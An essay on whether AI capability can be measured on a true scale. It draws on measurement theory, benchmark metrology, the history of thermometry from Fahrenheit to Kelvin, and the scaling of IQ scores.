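# Can AI capability be measured on a scale like temperature?

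## What is missing from the measurement of AI?

Measuring artificial intelligence means putting numbers on what AI systems can do. Developers use these numbers to compare systems, governments use them to decide when a system needs closer control, and forecasters use them to project where the technology will stand in a few years. Nearly all of the numbers come from tests, and it is not obvious what quantity a test score measures. Several researchers argue that the field has no instrument that measures capability the way a thermometer measures temperature, in units that mean the same thing everywhere.

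An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. Developers set the parameters through training, in which a computer processes a large amount of text or other data and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. A language model is trained mostly to predict the next piece of text, and its loss is its average error on this task. Computing power, or "compute", is the amount of arithmetic used in training. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as five hundred mathematics problems scored by the percentage solved. Capability means what a system can do when people set it up properly and it makes a real attempt, which can differ from its score on any given test. A model may fail a problem it can solve because the surrounding software cut off its answer, or pass one it could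 not have worked out because the solution was in its training data.

Some properties of AI systems can already be measured on a scale with a true zero, where "twice as much" makes sense. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) lists training time, energy consumption and the number of parameters as examples. Capability, the property most people want to know about, has no comparable scale.

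### Degrees, kelvins and test scores

In 1946 the psychophysicist S. S. Stevens sorted measurement scales by how much information their numbers carry. Scientists and philosophers generally accepted his classification, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*. His lowest type, the nominal scale, only names classes. An ordinal scale gives only order. For example, the Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest), but the gap between 3 and 4 doesn't necessarily equal the gap between 9 and 10.

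On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts. Going from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius is the same increase as going from 30 to 40. But 40 degrees is not twice as hot as 20, because zero Celsius is the freezing point of water and temperatures can fall well below it. A ratio scale has a true zero, which makes such comparisons valid. In kelvins the two temperatures are about 293 and 313, so the second is about 7 per cent higher than the first.

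In Fahrenheit, the three temperatures are 68, 86 and 104. The two steps are still equal, at 18 degrees each, but the highest temperature is now only about one and a half times the lowest, rather than twice. Whether one temperature is "twice" another therefore depends on the choice of scale.

Stevens made this a general rule. Readings on a ratio scale keep all their information when multiplied by a positive constant, as in converting inches to centimetres. On an interval scale one may also add a constant, and on an ordinal scale one may apply any function that keeps the order. A statement is about the world, rather than just the choice of numbers, only if it stays true under every conversion its scale allows.

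Suppose three models, released a year apart, solve 40, 50 and 60 problems out of 100, so progress looks steady. If the scores are only an ordinal measure of mathematical ability, it is equally valid to square them or take their square roots. Progress seems to accelerate with the squares, which are 1,600, 2,500 and 3,600, and to slow down with the square roots, which are about 6.3, 7.1 and 7.7. All three versions rank the models identically, and nothing in the data favours one of them.

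A count of solved problems has a true zero and a natural unit, but it is not a measure of the amount of ability, because it depends on which problems the test's designer chose. Suppose three models solve 40, 50 and 60 problems on a test of 100. If the designer adds another 100 that are just too hard for the second model but that the third can solve, the scores become 20, 25 and 80 per cent. Steady progress now looks like a sudden leap, although the models have not changed.

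Everyday claims about AI differ a good deal in how much they ask of a scale:

| Claim about AI | Scale it needs | A claim of the same kind about temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Model B is more capable than model A | Ordinal | The tea is hotter than the milk |
| The jump from B to C was bigger than the jump from A to B | Interval | It warmed up more this afternoon than this morning |
| Progress is accelerating | Interval, plus dates | Each hour brings a larger rise than the last |
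| C is ten times as capable as A | Ratio | 600 kelvins is twice 300 kelvins |

Even the top row is open to doubt. If A beats B at translation and B beats A at chess, there may be no fact about which is more capable overall, and Perrier allows that a single linear scale for capability might not exist. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* applies the same worry to charts of intelligence growing exponentially, arguing that the quantity they show cannot be intelligence unless intelligence can at least be put in a single order from less to more.

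Two widely used measures of AI capability rank models in much the same order but show different patterns of growth. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score per model that the research group Epoch AI fits to results on many benchmarks, has risen in roughly a straight line, with an upward bend in 2024. The time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes half the time, has grown exponentially. Whether AI is improving steadily or explosively therefore depends largely on which measure one uses.

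### What metrology asks of a reading

Scale types determine what a number can mean. Metrology, the science of measurement, adds requirements for how people obtain it. A reading of 38.2 °C from a clinical thermometer refers to a defined quantity, body temperature at a particular site. It has a unit, which Hermann von Helmholtz treated as essential in 1887 when he described measuring as finding the "denominate number", a number together with its unit, that expresses a magnitude. The maker calibrated the thermometer by comparing its readings with known temperatures and correcting the difference. The reading is traceable because those known temperatures came from a better instrument, which was checked against a still better one, in an unbroken chain back to a national standard. The reading also has a stated uncertainty, perhaps a tenth of a degree, so a nurse would disregard a change from 38.2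 to 38.3 °C.

In a score such as "71 per cent on a reasoning benchmark", the quantity being measured is vague. Perrier points out that the attributes people ascribe to AI, such as intelligence, capability and robustness, overlap or lack good definitions, and that researchers have little theoretical basis for combining them or even putting them in order. The unit is "per cent of these particular problems", which cannot be converted into per cent of some other set. Calibration and traceability work well for the electricity that a data centre draws, because engineers have instruments tied to international standards, but reasoning has no agreed reference state like melting ice for temperature.

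Researchers were criticising AI papers for omitting measurement uncertainty before today's chatbots existed. In *Metrology for AI*, Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) observed that nobody in other sciences reports a mass or a length without the instrument's precision (how much repeated readings vary) and resolution (the smallest change it can detect). They found that AI papers very often compared two systems on a dataset of human judgements without saying whether the dataset could detect the reported difference.

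*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly says that current approaches to assessing AI risks generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. It adds that many tests have weak validity. A test may measure test-taking artefacts instead of ability, its results may not carry over to real use, or it may fail to measure the abstract property it is meant to measure, such as a tendency to deceive. Psychologists call that property the construct, and the degree to which a test measures it construct validity.

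Missing error bars are easier to fix than the missing definition of the quantity being measured. Researchers could report error bars tomorrow if journals and laboratories insisted. The other fixes depend on having a definition, because without one researchers could calibrate a test carefully and still not know what it measures.

Perrier writes that the field "has little in the way of metrology" and likens it to a wild west of results that nobody can compare. He proposes a formal measurement theory for AI. It would start from observable relations, such as "system A is at least as capable as system B on these tasks", and identify the conditions those relations must meet before numbers can represent them. One such condition is transitivity, which means that if A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A must be at least as capable as C. The conditions that hold would determine whether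 the scale is ordinal, interval or ratio. The scales themselves have not yet been built. Perrier also thinks it would be useful to prove that some property of AI cannot be measured, since people will probably struggle to control a property they cannot measure.

### The argument in steps

From these complaints one can assemble a larger argument, in three steps:

1. No validated yardstick measures the capability of different AI systems, people and animals in common units.
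2. Without common units, the size of the gap between two systems is undefined, and so is the rate of progress.
3. Without defined sizes and rates, a forecast of what a model will be able to do, made before anyone has trained it, has no anchor.

Hardly anyone defends the whole chain in this form. Different writers hold different parts of it, and some of them would reject the rest.

David Gamez writes in *P* (2025) that no one has developed a practical measure for comparing the intelligence of humans, animals and AIs on a single ratio scale. In an earlier paper, *Measuring intelligence in natural and artificial systems*, he accepted that reasonable methods exist for humans but held that they extend only partly to other animals and not at all to artificial systems. He does not claim that a common measure is impossible, and both papers propose a universal one. The later proposal is based on how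 well an agent predicts its environment.

That difference matters for every later step of the argument. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) finds no objection in principle to measuring natural and artificial systems on commensurate scales, but concedes that psychologists have long struggled to do this even across human cultures. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* proposes scales intended to show what common benchmarks measure and to predict performance on new tasks. The first step of the argument describes the current state of a young field and should be dated, because it will stop being true if a proposal like this succeeds.

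The second step has its strongest supporters among people who follow AI forecasts. They objected repeatedly during 2026 that plotting benchmark scores against time and reading off slopes, bends and trends is arithmetic on numbers without natural units. They would keep the scores as rough rankings and records of milestones, but stop saying that AI is "halfway" to anything. A more radical version of the objection holds that even a test with perfect units would not be enough. A learner driver's score on a written test has to be converted first into knowledge of the rules of the road and then into driving skill, and nobody knows the shape of the second conversion. It usually preserves rankings, because people who know the rules better tend to drive better, but it does not preserve the size of the gaps between people. On this view, every existing measure of AI measures something related to capability,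 and the intervals on its axis are differences in that related thing rather than in capability itself.

Still, the second step is too strong. People can often put differences in capability in a rough order without a unit to measure them. For example, the gap between a program that cannot write a working line of code and one that maintains a large piece of software is wider than the gap between two successive versions of the latter. Defining the rate of AI progress would also require only a scale that covers AI systems, not one that includes crows and octopuses. And narrower quantities keep their own units. The cost of getting a given task done is measured in dollars, and it can halve whether or not "capability" is a meaningful quantity.

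How much the lack of a temperature-like scale matters depends on the use. A rule that tightens controls once a model passes a danger point needs only an ordering and a reliable way to recognise that point. But a safety margin is a distance, and an ordinal scale, which gives only order, can't show that a model is comfortably below the danger point. The *Singapore Consensus* says that better metrology would reduce uncertainty and with it the need for large margins.

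The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in *Without a theory of intelligence*, on his blog The Technium, that nobody knows what the metric for intelligence is, or whether intelligence is one thing or several. He thinks theory and prediction each require the other, and that a proper theory would tell developers before training a model, "not after a $100 million training run", whether their approach was anywhere near the best possible. He compares AI to the steam engine, which tinkerers improved slowly and wastefully for decades because they had no theory of heat. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, drew the same comparison in an interview with the Poggio Lab. *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, by the physicist Ganguli (2026), argues that we hardly understand how AI works and calls for a single science of artificial and biological networks. Kelly reports that a small group, whose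 conveners include the Berkeley neuroscientist Jacob Yates, is trying to found such a field.

The history of the steam engine only partly supports Kelly. Before any theory of heat engines existed, engineers at Cornish mines were comparing engines by their "duty", the weight of water raised one foot per bushel of coal. They could measure how much better one engine was than another, in units that mattered to whoever was paying for the coal. But they could not have known the limit of what an engine might do, which is what Kelly most wants to know about AI.

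The third step is also weakest here, because prediction does not require a unit of the thing predicted. A geologist who knows that one mineral is 7 on the Mohs scale and another is 5 can predict that the first will scratch the second, though neither number measures an amount of hardness. Similarly, a forecaster might predict that a planned model will pass a particular exam, or use a scaling law, a formula fitted to earlier models, to predict its loss from the computing power its developers intend to use. Experiments can test such forecasts, which could succeed even if nobody ever finds a unit of capability. They could also fail after somebody finds one, just as a thermometer measures today's temperature but cannot predict tomorrow's without a theory of the weather.

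## How did temperature become measurable before anyone knew what it was?

People used thermometers for more than two centuries without agreeing on what they measured. In 1848 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed the scale that led to today's kelvin. Yet he wrote in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale founded on Carnot's Theory* that converting heat into mechanical work was "probably impossible", even though steam engines do this. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the philosopher Hasok Chang, reconstructs how investigators made so much progress with so little knowledge. At almost every step they relied on an instrument that nobody had yet justified. NYU's lecture notes on the book present its tables and arguments chapter by chapter.

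### Ordering hot and cold

People first judged temperature by touch, which is unreliable. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in the same bowl of lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. The thermoscope, typically a tube in which air or liquid expands as it warms, was more consistent. *Kelvin*, a history by the US standards institute NIST, describes early thermoscopes as having no fixed scale or degrees. They could show that one thing was hotter than another, but not by how much.

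Chang argues that people first accepted thermoscopes because they mostly agreed with touch. The liquid in the glass tube rose near a fire and fell in snow. Once people trusted the thermoscope, they could believe it over touch in odd cases like the lukewarm bowl, which feels warm to one hand and cool to the other.

A thermoscope can also compare bodies that never touch, because of the zeroth law of thermodynamics. Two bodies in contact exchange heat until nothing more changes, and they are then in thermal equilibrium. If a thermoscope settles at the same mark in a cup of tea and in a bath, no heat will flow between the two when the cup is lowered into the bath. We know this from experience, because logic alone doesn't guarantee it. Two unmagnetised nails, for example, will each cling to a magnet but not to each other.

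Because equilibrium is transitive in this way, it sorts all bodies into groups, whatever their size or substance, and the direction of heat flow puts the groups in order. One number per group is then enough to predict which way heat will flow between any two bodies, but there is no guarantee that one number per AI system would be enough to predict how any two systems compare.

The zeroth law leaves open which numbers to assign to temperatures, and any numbers that rise from colder to hotter will do. Different thermometers generally yield different scales, so the lecture *Thermal Equilibrium and Empirical Temperature* treats a scale defined by a particular thermometer as one among many.

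### Finding a temperature that stays put

In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that thermometer makers marked their instruments by private standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another". To compare a reading in Paris with one in London, people needed fixed points, states that anyone could reproduce and that always had the same temperature. The NYU notes list some candidates. The physician Sanctorius used snow and a candle flame around 1600. Joachim Dalencé proposed freezing water and melting butter in 1688, and Isaac Newton chose melting snow and the heat of blood in 1701. Around 1727, John Fowler's upper point was the hottest water a person could bear with a hand held still.

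An experimenter can check a fixed point without a numbered scale. They mark the level of the liquid while the thermoscope stands in melting ice, then see whether it returns to the mark in fresh ice on another day. Melting ice did well on this test, but boiling water caused trouble for a hundred years.

Even the best thermometers of the 1770s gave boiling points for water that differed by several degrees Fahrenheit, according to Granados Mateo in *How scientists made temperature measurable*. In 1776 the Royal Society in London appointed a committee to address the problem, with Henry Cavendish among its members. One cause was air pressure, so the committee specified a standard pressure of 29.8 inches of mercury. Another was that the mercury in the stem could be cooler than the mercury in the bulb, so the committee had people immerse the whole thermometer.

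The boiling point also depended on how the water boiled. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, found that water warms by more than a degree between the first bubbles and a full rolling boil. He suspected that the early bubbles were dissolved air escaping, so he removed the air by shaking a flask of water for most of his waking hours over four weeks. At normal pressure, the airless water reached 112.2 °C before boiling explosively.

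Other investigators found more variation in the boiling point. In 1812 Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac reported that water boiled at 100.000 °C in a metal vessel but at 101.232 °C in a glass one, and that dropping iron filings into the glass vessel lowered the boiling point to 100.000 °C. By 1869 Georg Krebs had heated liquid water to 200 °C.

Thermometer makers kept the boiling point as a fixed point by measuring the steam above the water rather than the water, as Cavendish recommended. François Marcet confirmed in 1842 that when water boiled at over 105 °C, its steam stayed within a few tenths of a degree of 100. But around 1880 John Aitken showed that steam needs dust to condense at its usual temperature, and that in dust-free air it can cool further and remain vapour. The steam point had seemed fixed because air is nearly always dusty and nobody had thought to filter it.

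Chang has since repeated many of the boiling experiments himself, and writes in *The Myth of the Boiling Point* (2007) that pure water does not always boil at 100 °C, even at normal pressure. A companion discussion, *Why don't we all know about the variations?*, explains that people rarely notice because they nearly always boil water in the same way, in a broad vessel heated from below. Boiling water could therefore serve as a fixed point, but only if it was boiled in a specified way.

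### Heat is not temperature

With two fixed points and a ruler, anyone could mark off a hundred degrees. Around 1760, the Scottish chemist Joseph Black showed that these degrees did not measure amounts of heat, as it was natural to suppose they did. Melting ice absorbs a great deal of heat but stays at 0 °C throughout. Thomson, using Black's result with a slight later correction, found that melting ice takes about as much heat as warming the same weight of water by 79 degrees.

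Substances also differ in heat capacity, the heat needed to warm a given amount by one degree. Mercury needs only about a thirtieth as much heat as the same weight of water. The amount of a substance matters too. A lukewarm bath can hold far more heat than a cup of boiling tea because it contains much more water, though heat will still flow from the tea to the bath.

Black's pupil William Irvine tried to reconnect the two notions. He proposed that a body's total heat equals its heat capacity times its absolute temperature, counted from a state with no heat. When ice melts, its capacity rises, so it must absorb extra heat to stay at the same temperature. On this theory, the absolute temperature of melting ice equals the heat absorbed in melting divided by the rise in capacity, both of which can be measured.

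Irvine's own data for ice and water gave a value of −900 °F for absolute zero. Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace got results between −600 and −14,000 °C, and John Dalton's ranged from −4,000 to −11,000 °F. If the formula had described a real property of bodies, the results should have roughly agreed, but they differed by thousands of degrees.

### Which thermometer is right?

Makers could mark a mercury, an alcohol and a water thermometer at the same two fixed points and divide each stem into a hundred equal parts. The NYU notes on Chang's second chapter, NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, give readings for three such instruments:

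| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Imagine a pan that takes ten minutes to go from 0 to 25 by the mercury thermometer and another ten to go from 25 to 50. By mercury it has warmed steadily. By the water thermometer it gained 5 degrees and then 21, so it sped up about fourfold. (Water is a poor choice for a further reason. It contracts between 0 and about 4 °C before it begins to expand, so near freezing a water thermometer cannot even put temperatures in the right order.)

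At most one of the three liquids can expand evenly with temperature. To find out which, if any, we would have to plot each liquid's volume against the true temperature and look for a straight line. But we would need a thermometer we already trusted to know the true temperature. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, from the Greek word for law. We want to know a quantity X that we can't observe, so we infer it from a quantity Y that we can, using a law X = *f*(Y). Testing the law requires values of both, but we have no values of X until we trust the law. Cupples (2018), in *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task*, finds the same circularity in attempts to measure quality of life.

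One solution is to pick a liquid and define its expansion as even. That ends the argument, but then "mercury expands evenly" is no longer a discovery about mercury, and someone who chooses alcohol instead isn't wrong.

De Luc thought he could do better by mixing water. When equal amounts at 0 and 100 °C are stirred together in an insulated vessel, the hot half loses as much heat as the cold half gains, so the mixture should be at exactly 50 °C, whatever any thermometer shows. Other proportions give other points on the scale. De Luc used a scale with 80 degrees between freezing and boiling, which makes the midpoint 40. In that mixture his mercury thermometer read 38.6, olive oil 37.8, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. Mercury came closest, and De Luc exclaimed that nature had surely given us this metal for making thermometers.

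The method assumes that a gram of water takes the same heat to go from 10 to 11 °C as from 90 to 91 °C. If water instead needed 10 per cent more heat per degree above 50 °C than below, a gram at 100 °C would hold 105 units of heat, counting from 0 °C, rather than 100. After mixing with a gram at 0 °C, each gram would have 52.5 units, and the mixture would be at about 52.3 °C rather than 50 °C. Checking whether water behaves like this means measuring its heat capacity at different temperatures, which requires a thermometer whose degrees are already known to be equal.

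De Luc's contemporaries saw that he had not shown water's heat capacity to be constant. Dalton wrote in 1808 that mixing hot and cold water was of little use until somebody had settled the question. He believed that the true temperatures of such mixtures were higher than De Luc's figures, while René-Just Haüy, who had a different theory of heat, had argued five years earlier that they were lower. Water's heat capacity varies by only about 1 per cent between freezing and boiling, so De Luc's assumption was nearly right, though he had no way of knowing it.

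### Regnault asks for less

In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault stopped trying to prove that any thermometer gave the true temperature. He required only that thermometers of one type agree with each other, even when they were built with differences that shouldn't matter. Chang calls this property comparability. Testing for it requires no theory of heat, only the assumption that a body has no more than one temperature at a time.

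Mercury thermometers failed to agree with one another because the liquid's apparent expansion depends partly on how the glass around it expands, and makers used different kinds of glass. When Regnault's air thermometer stood at 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal glass from Choisy-le-Roi read 360.5 °C and one made of ordinary glass read 354.0 °C, although both were correct at 0 and 100 °C.

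An air thermometer holds a quantity of air at constant volume, so that its pressure shows the temperature. Regnault compared thermometers containing different amounts of air. At 0 °C, the pressure was 763 millimetres of mercury in one and 583 in another. At the hottest comparison they read 339.68 °C and 339.39 °C, and they agreed more closely at every other comparison. Not all gases agreed this closely with air, and a thermometer filled with sulphur dioxide read 317.73 °C when the air thermometer read 320.68 °C.

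Regnault even used one of the mercury thermometers he had discredited, to measure the temperature of the air in his apparatus's connecting tubes. Chang defends this by arguing that the tubes held so little air that an error in its temperature hardly affected the result, and that in any case the test was whether the final readings agreed, however Regnault had obtained them.

Regnault's test can rule instruments out, but it has two gaps. If two types of thermometer had each been perfectly consistent but had disagreed, he would have had no way to choose between them. Consistency also does not guarantee that the degrees are equal. If two air thermometers agree, the squares of their readings agree as well, so thermometers marked with the squares would also pass. Laplace and others had theoretical reasons to think that gases expand evenly, but these depended on the idea that heat is a fluid, which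 physicists later gave up.

A field can run a test like Regnault's without a theory of the quantity it measures, so AI evaluators could run one now. Passing it would show that a family of tests gives consistent readings, but not that the intervals between those readings are meaningful.

### A scale that depends on no substance

Thomson admired Regnault's work but thought it left thermometry without a principle. He wrote that the scale in use was an "arbitrary series of numbered points of reference", because someone had to choose a particular gas at a particular pressure as the standard. He found a principle in the theory of steam engines that the French engineer Sadi Carnot had published in 1824.

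A heat engine takes in heat from a hot body, does work, and gives out heat to a cold body. Carnot's ideal version has four strokes. A gas in a cylinder draws heat from the hot body and expands at a steady temperature. It then expands further and cools, with no heat passing in or out. Next the piston compresses the gas at the lower temperature while it gives out heat to the cold body. Finally the piston compresses it further, with no heat passing in or out, until it returns to its starting temperature and volume. Because there is no friction and no heat flows between bodies at different temperatures, the cycle can also run backwards, using work to carry heat from the cold body to the hot one.

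No engine working between the same two temperatures can be more efficient than a reversible one. If engine A got more work than reversible engine B out of the same heat, A could drive B backwards, so that B returned to the hot body all the heat A had taken from it. B would need less work than A produced, so some would be left over. Carnot, who believed that heat was indestructible, concluded that this would be work from nothing. On the modern view, the work would come from cooling a single body, which no machine has ever done. So all reversible engines between two given temperatures are equally efficient, and that efficiency depends only on the temperatures, whether the engine runs on air, steam or anything else.

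*A History of Thermodynamics* (Saslow, 2020) gives the ratio of work W obtained to heat Q, for a small drop in temperature *dt*, as W/Q = *dt*/C(*t*), where C depends on the temperature but not on the material. In 1848 Thomson defined a degree as the drop in temperature that yields a fixed amount of work per unit of heat. He had a colleague calculate the new scale from Regnault's data on steam, keeping 0 and 100 where they were. An air-thermometer reading of 20 became 22.2, and 200 became 180.4. The new scale had no lowest number, and the air thermometer's −273, where the volume of the gas would shrink to nothing, was infinitely far down.

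Then James Joule persuaded him that engines do turn heat into work, so that less heat comes out than goes in. This gave Thomson a simpler definition, which he published in 1854:

T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

Q₁ is the heat that a reversible engine takes in from the hot body, Q₂ is the heat it gives out to the cold body, and T₁ and T₂ are the bodies' absolute temperatures. The definition is consistent because the heat ratios multiply. If a second engine takes in Q₂ and gives out Q₃ to an even colder body, then Q₁/Q₂ × Q₂/Q₃ = Q₁/Q₃.

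An ideal engine running between boiling water and melting ice gives out 100 joules of heat for every 136.6 it takes in. If we give the two temperatures that same ratio and keep the Celsius scale's 100 degrees between them, melting ice is at 100 ÷ 0.366, or about 273 degrees above absolute zero. "Twice as hot" then has a physical meaning, which is that an ideal engine working between the two temperatures, such as 600 and 300 kelvins, gives out half the heat it takes in.

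### From an imaginary engine to the kelvin

Nobody can build a perfectly reversible engine, so Thomson and Joule needed something real that would behave like one. An ideal gas, whose molecules take up no room and don't attract each other, would meet that need. When it expands at a steady temperature, all the heat it absorbs becomes work. The amount of heat is proportional to the gas-thermometer temperature, counted from −273 °C, times the logarithm of the factor by which the gas expands. In Carnot's cycle, the gas expands in the hot stroke by the same factor as it shrinks in the cold one, so the logarithms cancel and Q₁/Q₂ equals the ratio of the two gas temperatures. An ideal-gas thermometer therefore reads absolute temperature directly.

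Real gases deviate slightly from ideal behavior, and Thomson and Joule worked out by how much. They forced gas through a narrow opening and measured how its temperature changed. An ideal gas would come out at the same temperature, but most real gases come out slightly cooler, and they calculated corrections from the size of the change. The corrections were small. According to NYU's notes on the fourth chapter of Chang's *Inventing Temperature*, the air thermometer read 40.04 at 40 degrees above melting ice on the absolute scale, and 299.59 at 300 degrees.

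These corrections relied on readings from uncorrected thermometers, so the method was circular again, but only slightly. Later in the century, Callendar and Le Chatelier put air-thermometer readings into the correction formula as if they were absolute temperatures, corrected the thermometer, and could then repeat the calculation with the better readings. If each round changes the answer less than the one before, the error in the initial readings stops mattering. Experimenters can also lower the gas's pressure, because different gases behave more alike as their pressure approaches zero.

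Until 2019, metrologists defined the kelvin by a fixed point, assigning 273.16 kelvins to the triple point of water, the one temperature and pressure at which ice, water and vapour exist together. Since May 2019 they have defined it by fixing the Boltzmann constant at exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The constant relates temperature to energy, since molecules in a gas at temperature T have an average energy of motion of three halves of the constant times T. Before the value was fixed, laboratories measured it by different methods, including the speed of sound in a gas and the electrical noise in a resistor, and the best results agreed to within a few parts in a million. The definition no longer depends on water, so the temperature of the triple point now has to be measured.

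The size of the kelvin is still arbitrary. University of Victoria notes describe the Rankine scale, which also starts at absolute zero but uses degrees the size of Fahrenheit's. Ice melts at about 492 degrees Rankine or 273 kelvins, but the ratio of water's boiling point to its melting point is 1.366 on both scales.

Thomson's 1848 and 1854 temperature scales are both independent of any particular substance, but the 1848 scale is essentially the logarithm of the 1854 scale, T. Going from 100 to 200 kelvins and going from 200 to 400 are equal steps on the 1848 scale, but the second step is twice as large on the 1854 scale. The behavior of engines determines the ratio Q₁/Q₂, but not whether to use T or its logarithm. Physicists use T because it makes their laws simpler, such as the law that the pressure of a thin gas at constant volume is proportional to its temperature. Even for temperature,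 then, which gaps are equal depends partly on which laws people want to keep simple. An absolute scale of intelligence would require the same choice.

### What justified the readings?

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Investigators begin with a standard they can't justify, use it to build a better one, and then use the new one to correct the original. Borrowing from the philosopher Otto Neurath, he compares them to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea because they can never put it in dry dock. On this view, the only justification for a temperature reading is how well it fits with other readings and with the laws that use them.

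The freezing of mercury is an example. In the Siberian winters of the 1730s, Johann Gmelin recorded −120 °F, not realising that the mercury in his thermometer had frozen. Thomas Hutchins later put mercury's freezing point at about −40 (the same in Fahrenheit and Celsius), but he used a mercury thermometer, so he had to assume that mercury contracts evenly almost until it freezes. In 1837 Claude Pouillet compared several kinds of instrument in the same range. A thermocouple, which measures temperature by the current across a junction of two metals, gave −40.5 °C. Six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of that, and the thermocouple's readings also tracked those of an air thermometer. None of these instruments was better justified than the others, as the NYU notes on Chang's third chapter explain.

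The potter Josiah Wedgwood had less success with high temperatures. In 1782 he began measuring the heat of kilns by how much small pieces of clay shrank in them, and he linked his scale to Fahrenheit's through the expansion of a piece of silver. His scale put the melting point of silver at 4,717 °F and that of copper at 4,587 °F. The modern values are about 1,763 °F and 1,984 °F, so his figures were far too high and in the wrong order. His critics used the expansion of platinum, the cooling times of hot objects and the amount of ice that a hot object melted. Each of these methods also rested on an unproved assumption, and Chang judged them no better founded than Wedgwood's clay. They prevailed because they agreed with each other much better than any of them agreed with the clay.

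But instruments can also agree because they share a flaw. Two mercury thermometers made of the same glass will agree at 350 °C and both be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, realists about measurement argue that different procedures give similar results because they respond to the same facts. If so, agreement is evidence of a common cause, and the evidence is stronger when the instruments have less in common. Pouillet's result is so persuasive because air, alcohol and a bismuth–copper junction have very little in common apart from being exposed to the same cold.

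It is still evidence rather than proof, because two distinct properties can rise together over the range that people happen to test. As a pan of water heats up, its temperature and the heat it has absorbed rise together for several minutes. An experimenter who stopped before the water boiled could mistake them for one quantity, but boiling water keeps absorbing heat without getting hotter.

Chang and the realists would trust the same thermometers, but they disagree about whether absolute temperature had values before people could measure it. Chang holds that an abstract concept like this gets its values only once people have successfully tied it to physical operations. A realist replies that this makes it hard to say what Regnault's mercury thermometers were getting wrong. I think this reply is too quick if the complaint is only about inconsistency, which can be detected without knowing a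 true value, but the realist seems to have the stronger argument about error.

Historians also disagree about when temperature became a quantity. *History of 'temperature'* (McCaskey, 2020) argues that the invention of the thermometer had little effect on the concept, and gives much more weight to Fahrenheit's reliable instrument and to Thomson's effort to make the degree a unit of measure. *Daniel Gabriel Fahrenheit and the Birth of Precision Thermometry* (Dove, 2022) likewise credits Fahrenheit with much of what people now take for granted. In 1714 a learned journal described his thermometers as a new kind because they agreed with one another. *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (Sherry, 2011) instead credits Black, whose work around 1760 made it possible to tell whether an instrument measures differences in temperature or only ranks temperatures.

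The three dates mark different achievements: instruments that match, intervals that have physical consequences, and a unit that doesn't depend on any particular substance. Everyday language changed well before the last of these achievements. In 1753 the *Pennsylvania Gazette* reported that the liquor in a thermometer had risen thirty degrees. By 1785 it was recommending sixty or seventy degrees as the proper temperature for adding rennet to milk, more than sixty years before Thomson found a principle that could make all degrees equal.

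## Are human mental abilities quantities, or only rankings?

In 1860 the German physicist Gustav Fechner described a way to measure the strength of a sensation. He looked for the smallest change in a stimulus, such as a sound, that a person could notice, and he assumed that each such step added the same amount of sensation. On that assumption, one can count the steps like inches, and each doubling of a sound's physical intensity adds the same amount of loudness. But the experiments couldn't show that the steps were equal.

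The physiologist Johannes von Kries objected in 1882 that equating two increments of sensation made no more sense than asking what length equals one second. He thought nobody could say what it would mean for one pain to be exactly ten times as strong as another. Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, traces similar complaints back to medieval scholars, who denied that heat was a quantity because putting two hot bodies in contact does not produce a greater heat.

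The physicist Norman Campbell raised a related objection. We can show that lengths and weights add up by laying two rods end to end or putting two weights in one pan, but we can't combine sensations this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Campbell concluded that psychologists had only put sensations in order, which did not justify using sums and ratios. A 1940 report for the British Association for the Advancement of Science criticised S. S. Stevens's loudness scale on these grounds. Six years later, Stevens published his classification of scales and defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules. By that definition, anyone who scores a test consistently is measuring something, whether or not the thing has equal degrees.

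### How an IQ score gets its intervals

An intelligence test is scored in points, which the publisher converts to an IQ by comparing them with the scores of a large sample of people of the same age who took the test earlier. Suppose a thirty-year-old gets 62 points, a higher score than 84 per cent of the sample her age. On a normal curve, the symmetrical bell shape, the value with 84 per cent of the area to its left is one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above the average. By convention, the average IQ is 100 and a standard deviation is 15 points, so her IQ is 115.

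| Share of age group scoring lower | Standard deviations from average | IQ |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −2 | 70 |
| 16% | −1 | 85 |
| 50% | 0 | 100 |
| 84% | +1 | 115 |
| 98% | +2 | 130 |

The conversion to IQ preserves the order of people's raw scores but not the spacing between them. If raw scores of 50, 62 and 66 become IQs of 100, 115 and 130, then gaps of 12 and 4 raw points both become 15 IQ points. The new spacing comes from the bell curve, which the test's publisher chose. If the publisher had chosen a flat distribution from 0 to 100, the same three people would score 50, 84 and 98, and the upper gap would be less than half the size of the lower one.

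A bell curve of IQ scores is no evidence about the distribution of intelligence, because we have no independent unit for measuring ability. People sometimes defend the choice of a bell curve by arguing that ability is probably distributed like height, which roughly follows one. But we know how height is distributed because we can measure it in centimetres without first assuming a distribution. Body weight, which we can also measure independently, has a long upper tail.

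A cut-off score requires only a ranking. In the United States, for example, whether a convicted murderer can be executed may depend on whether his IQ is above or below about 70. But Barrett points out in *Barrett View #5* that the calculations around the cut-off, including the confidence intervals, all treat intelligence as varying in equal intervals, so a lawyer could fairly ask for evidence that it does.

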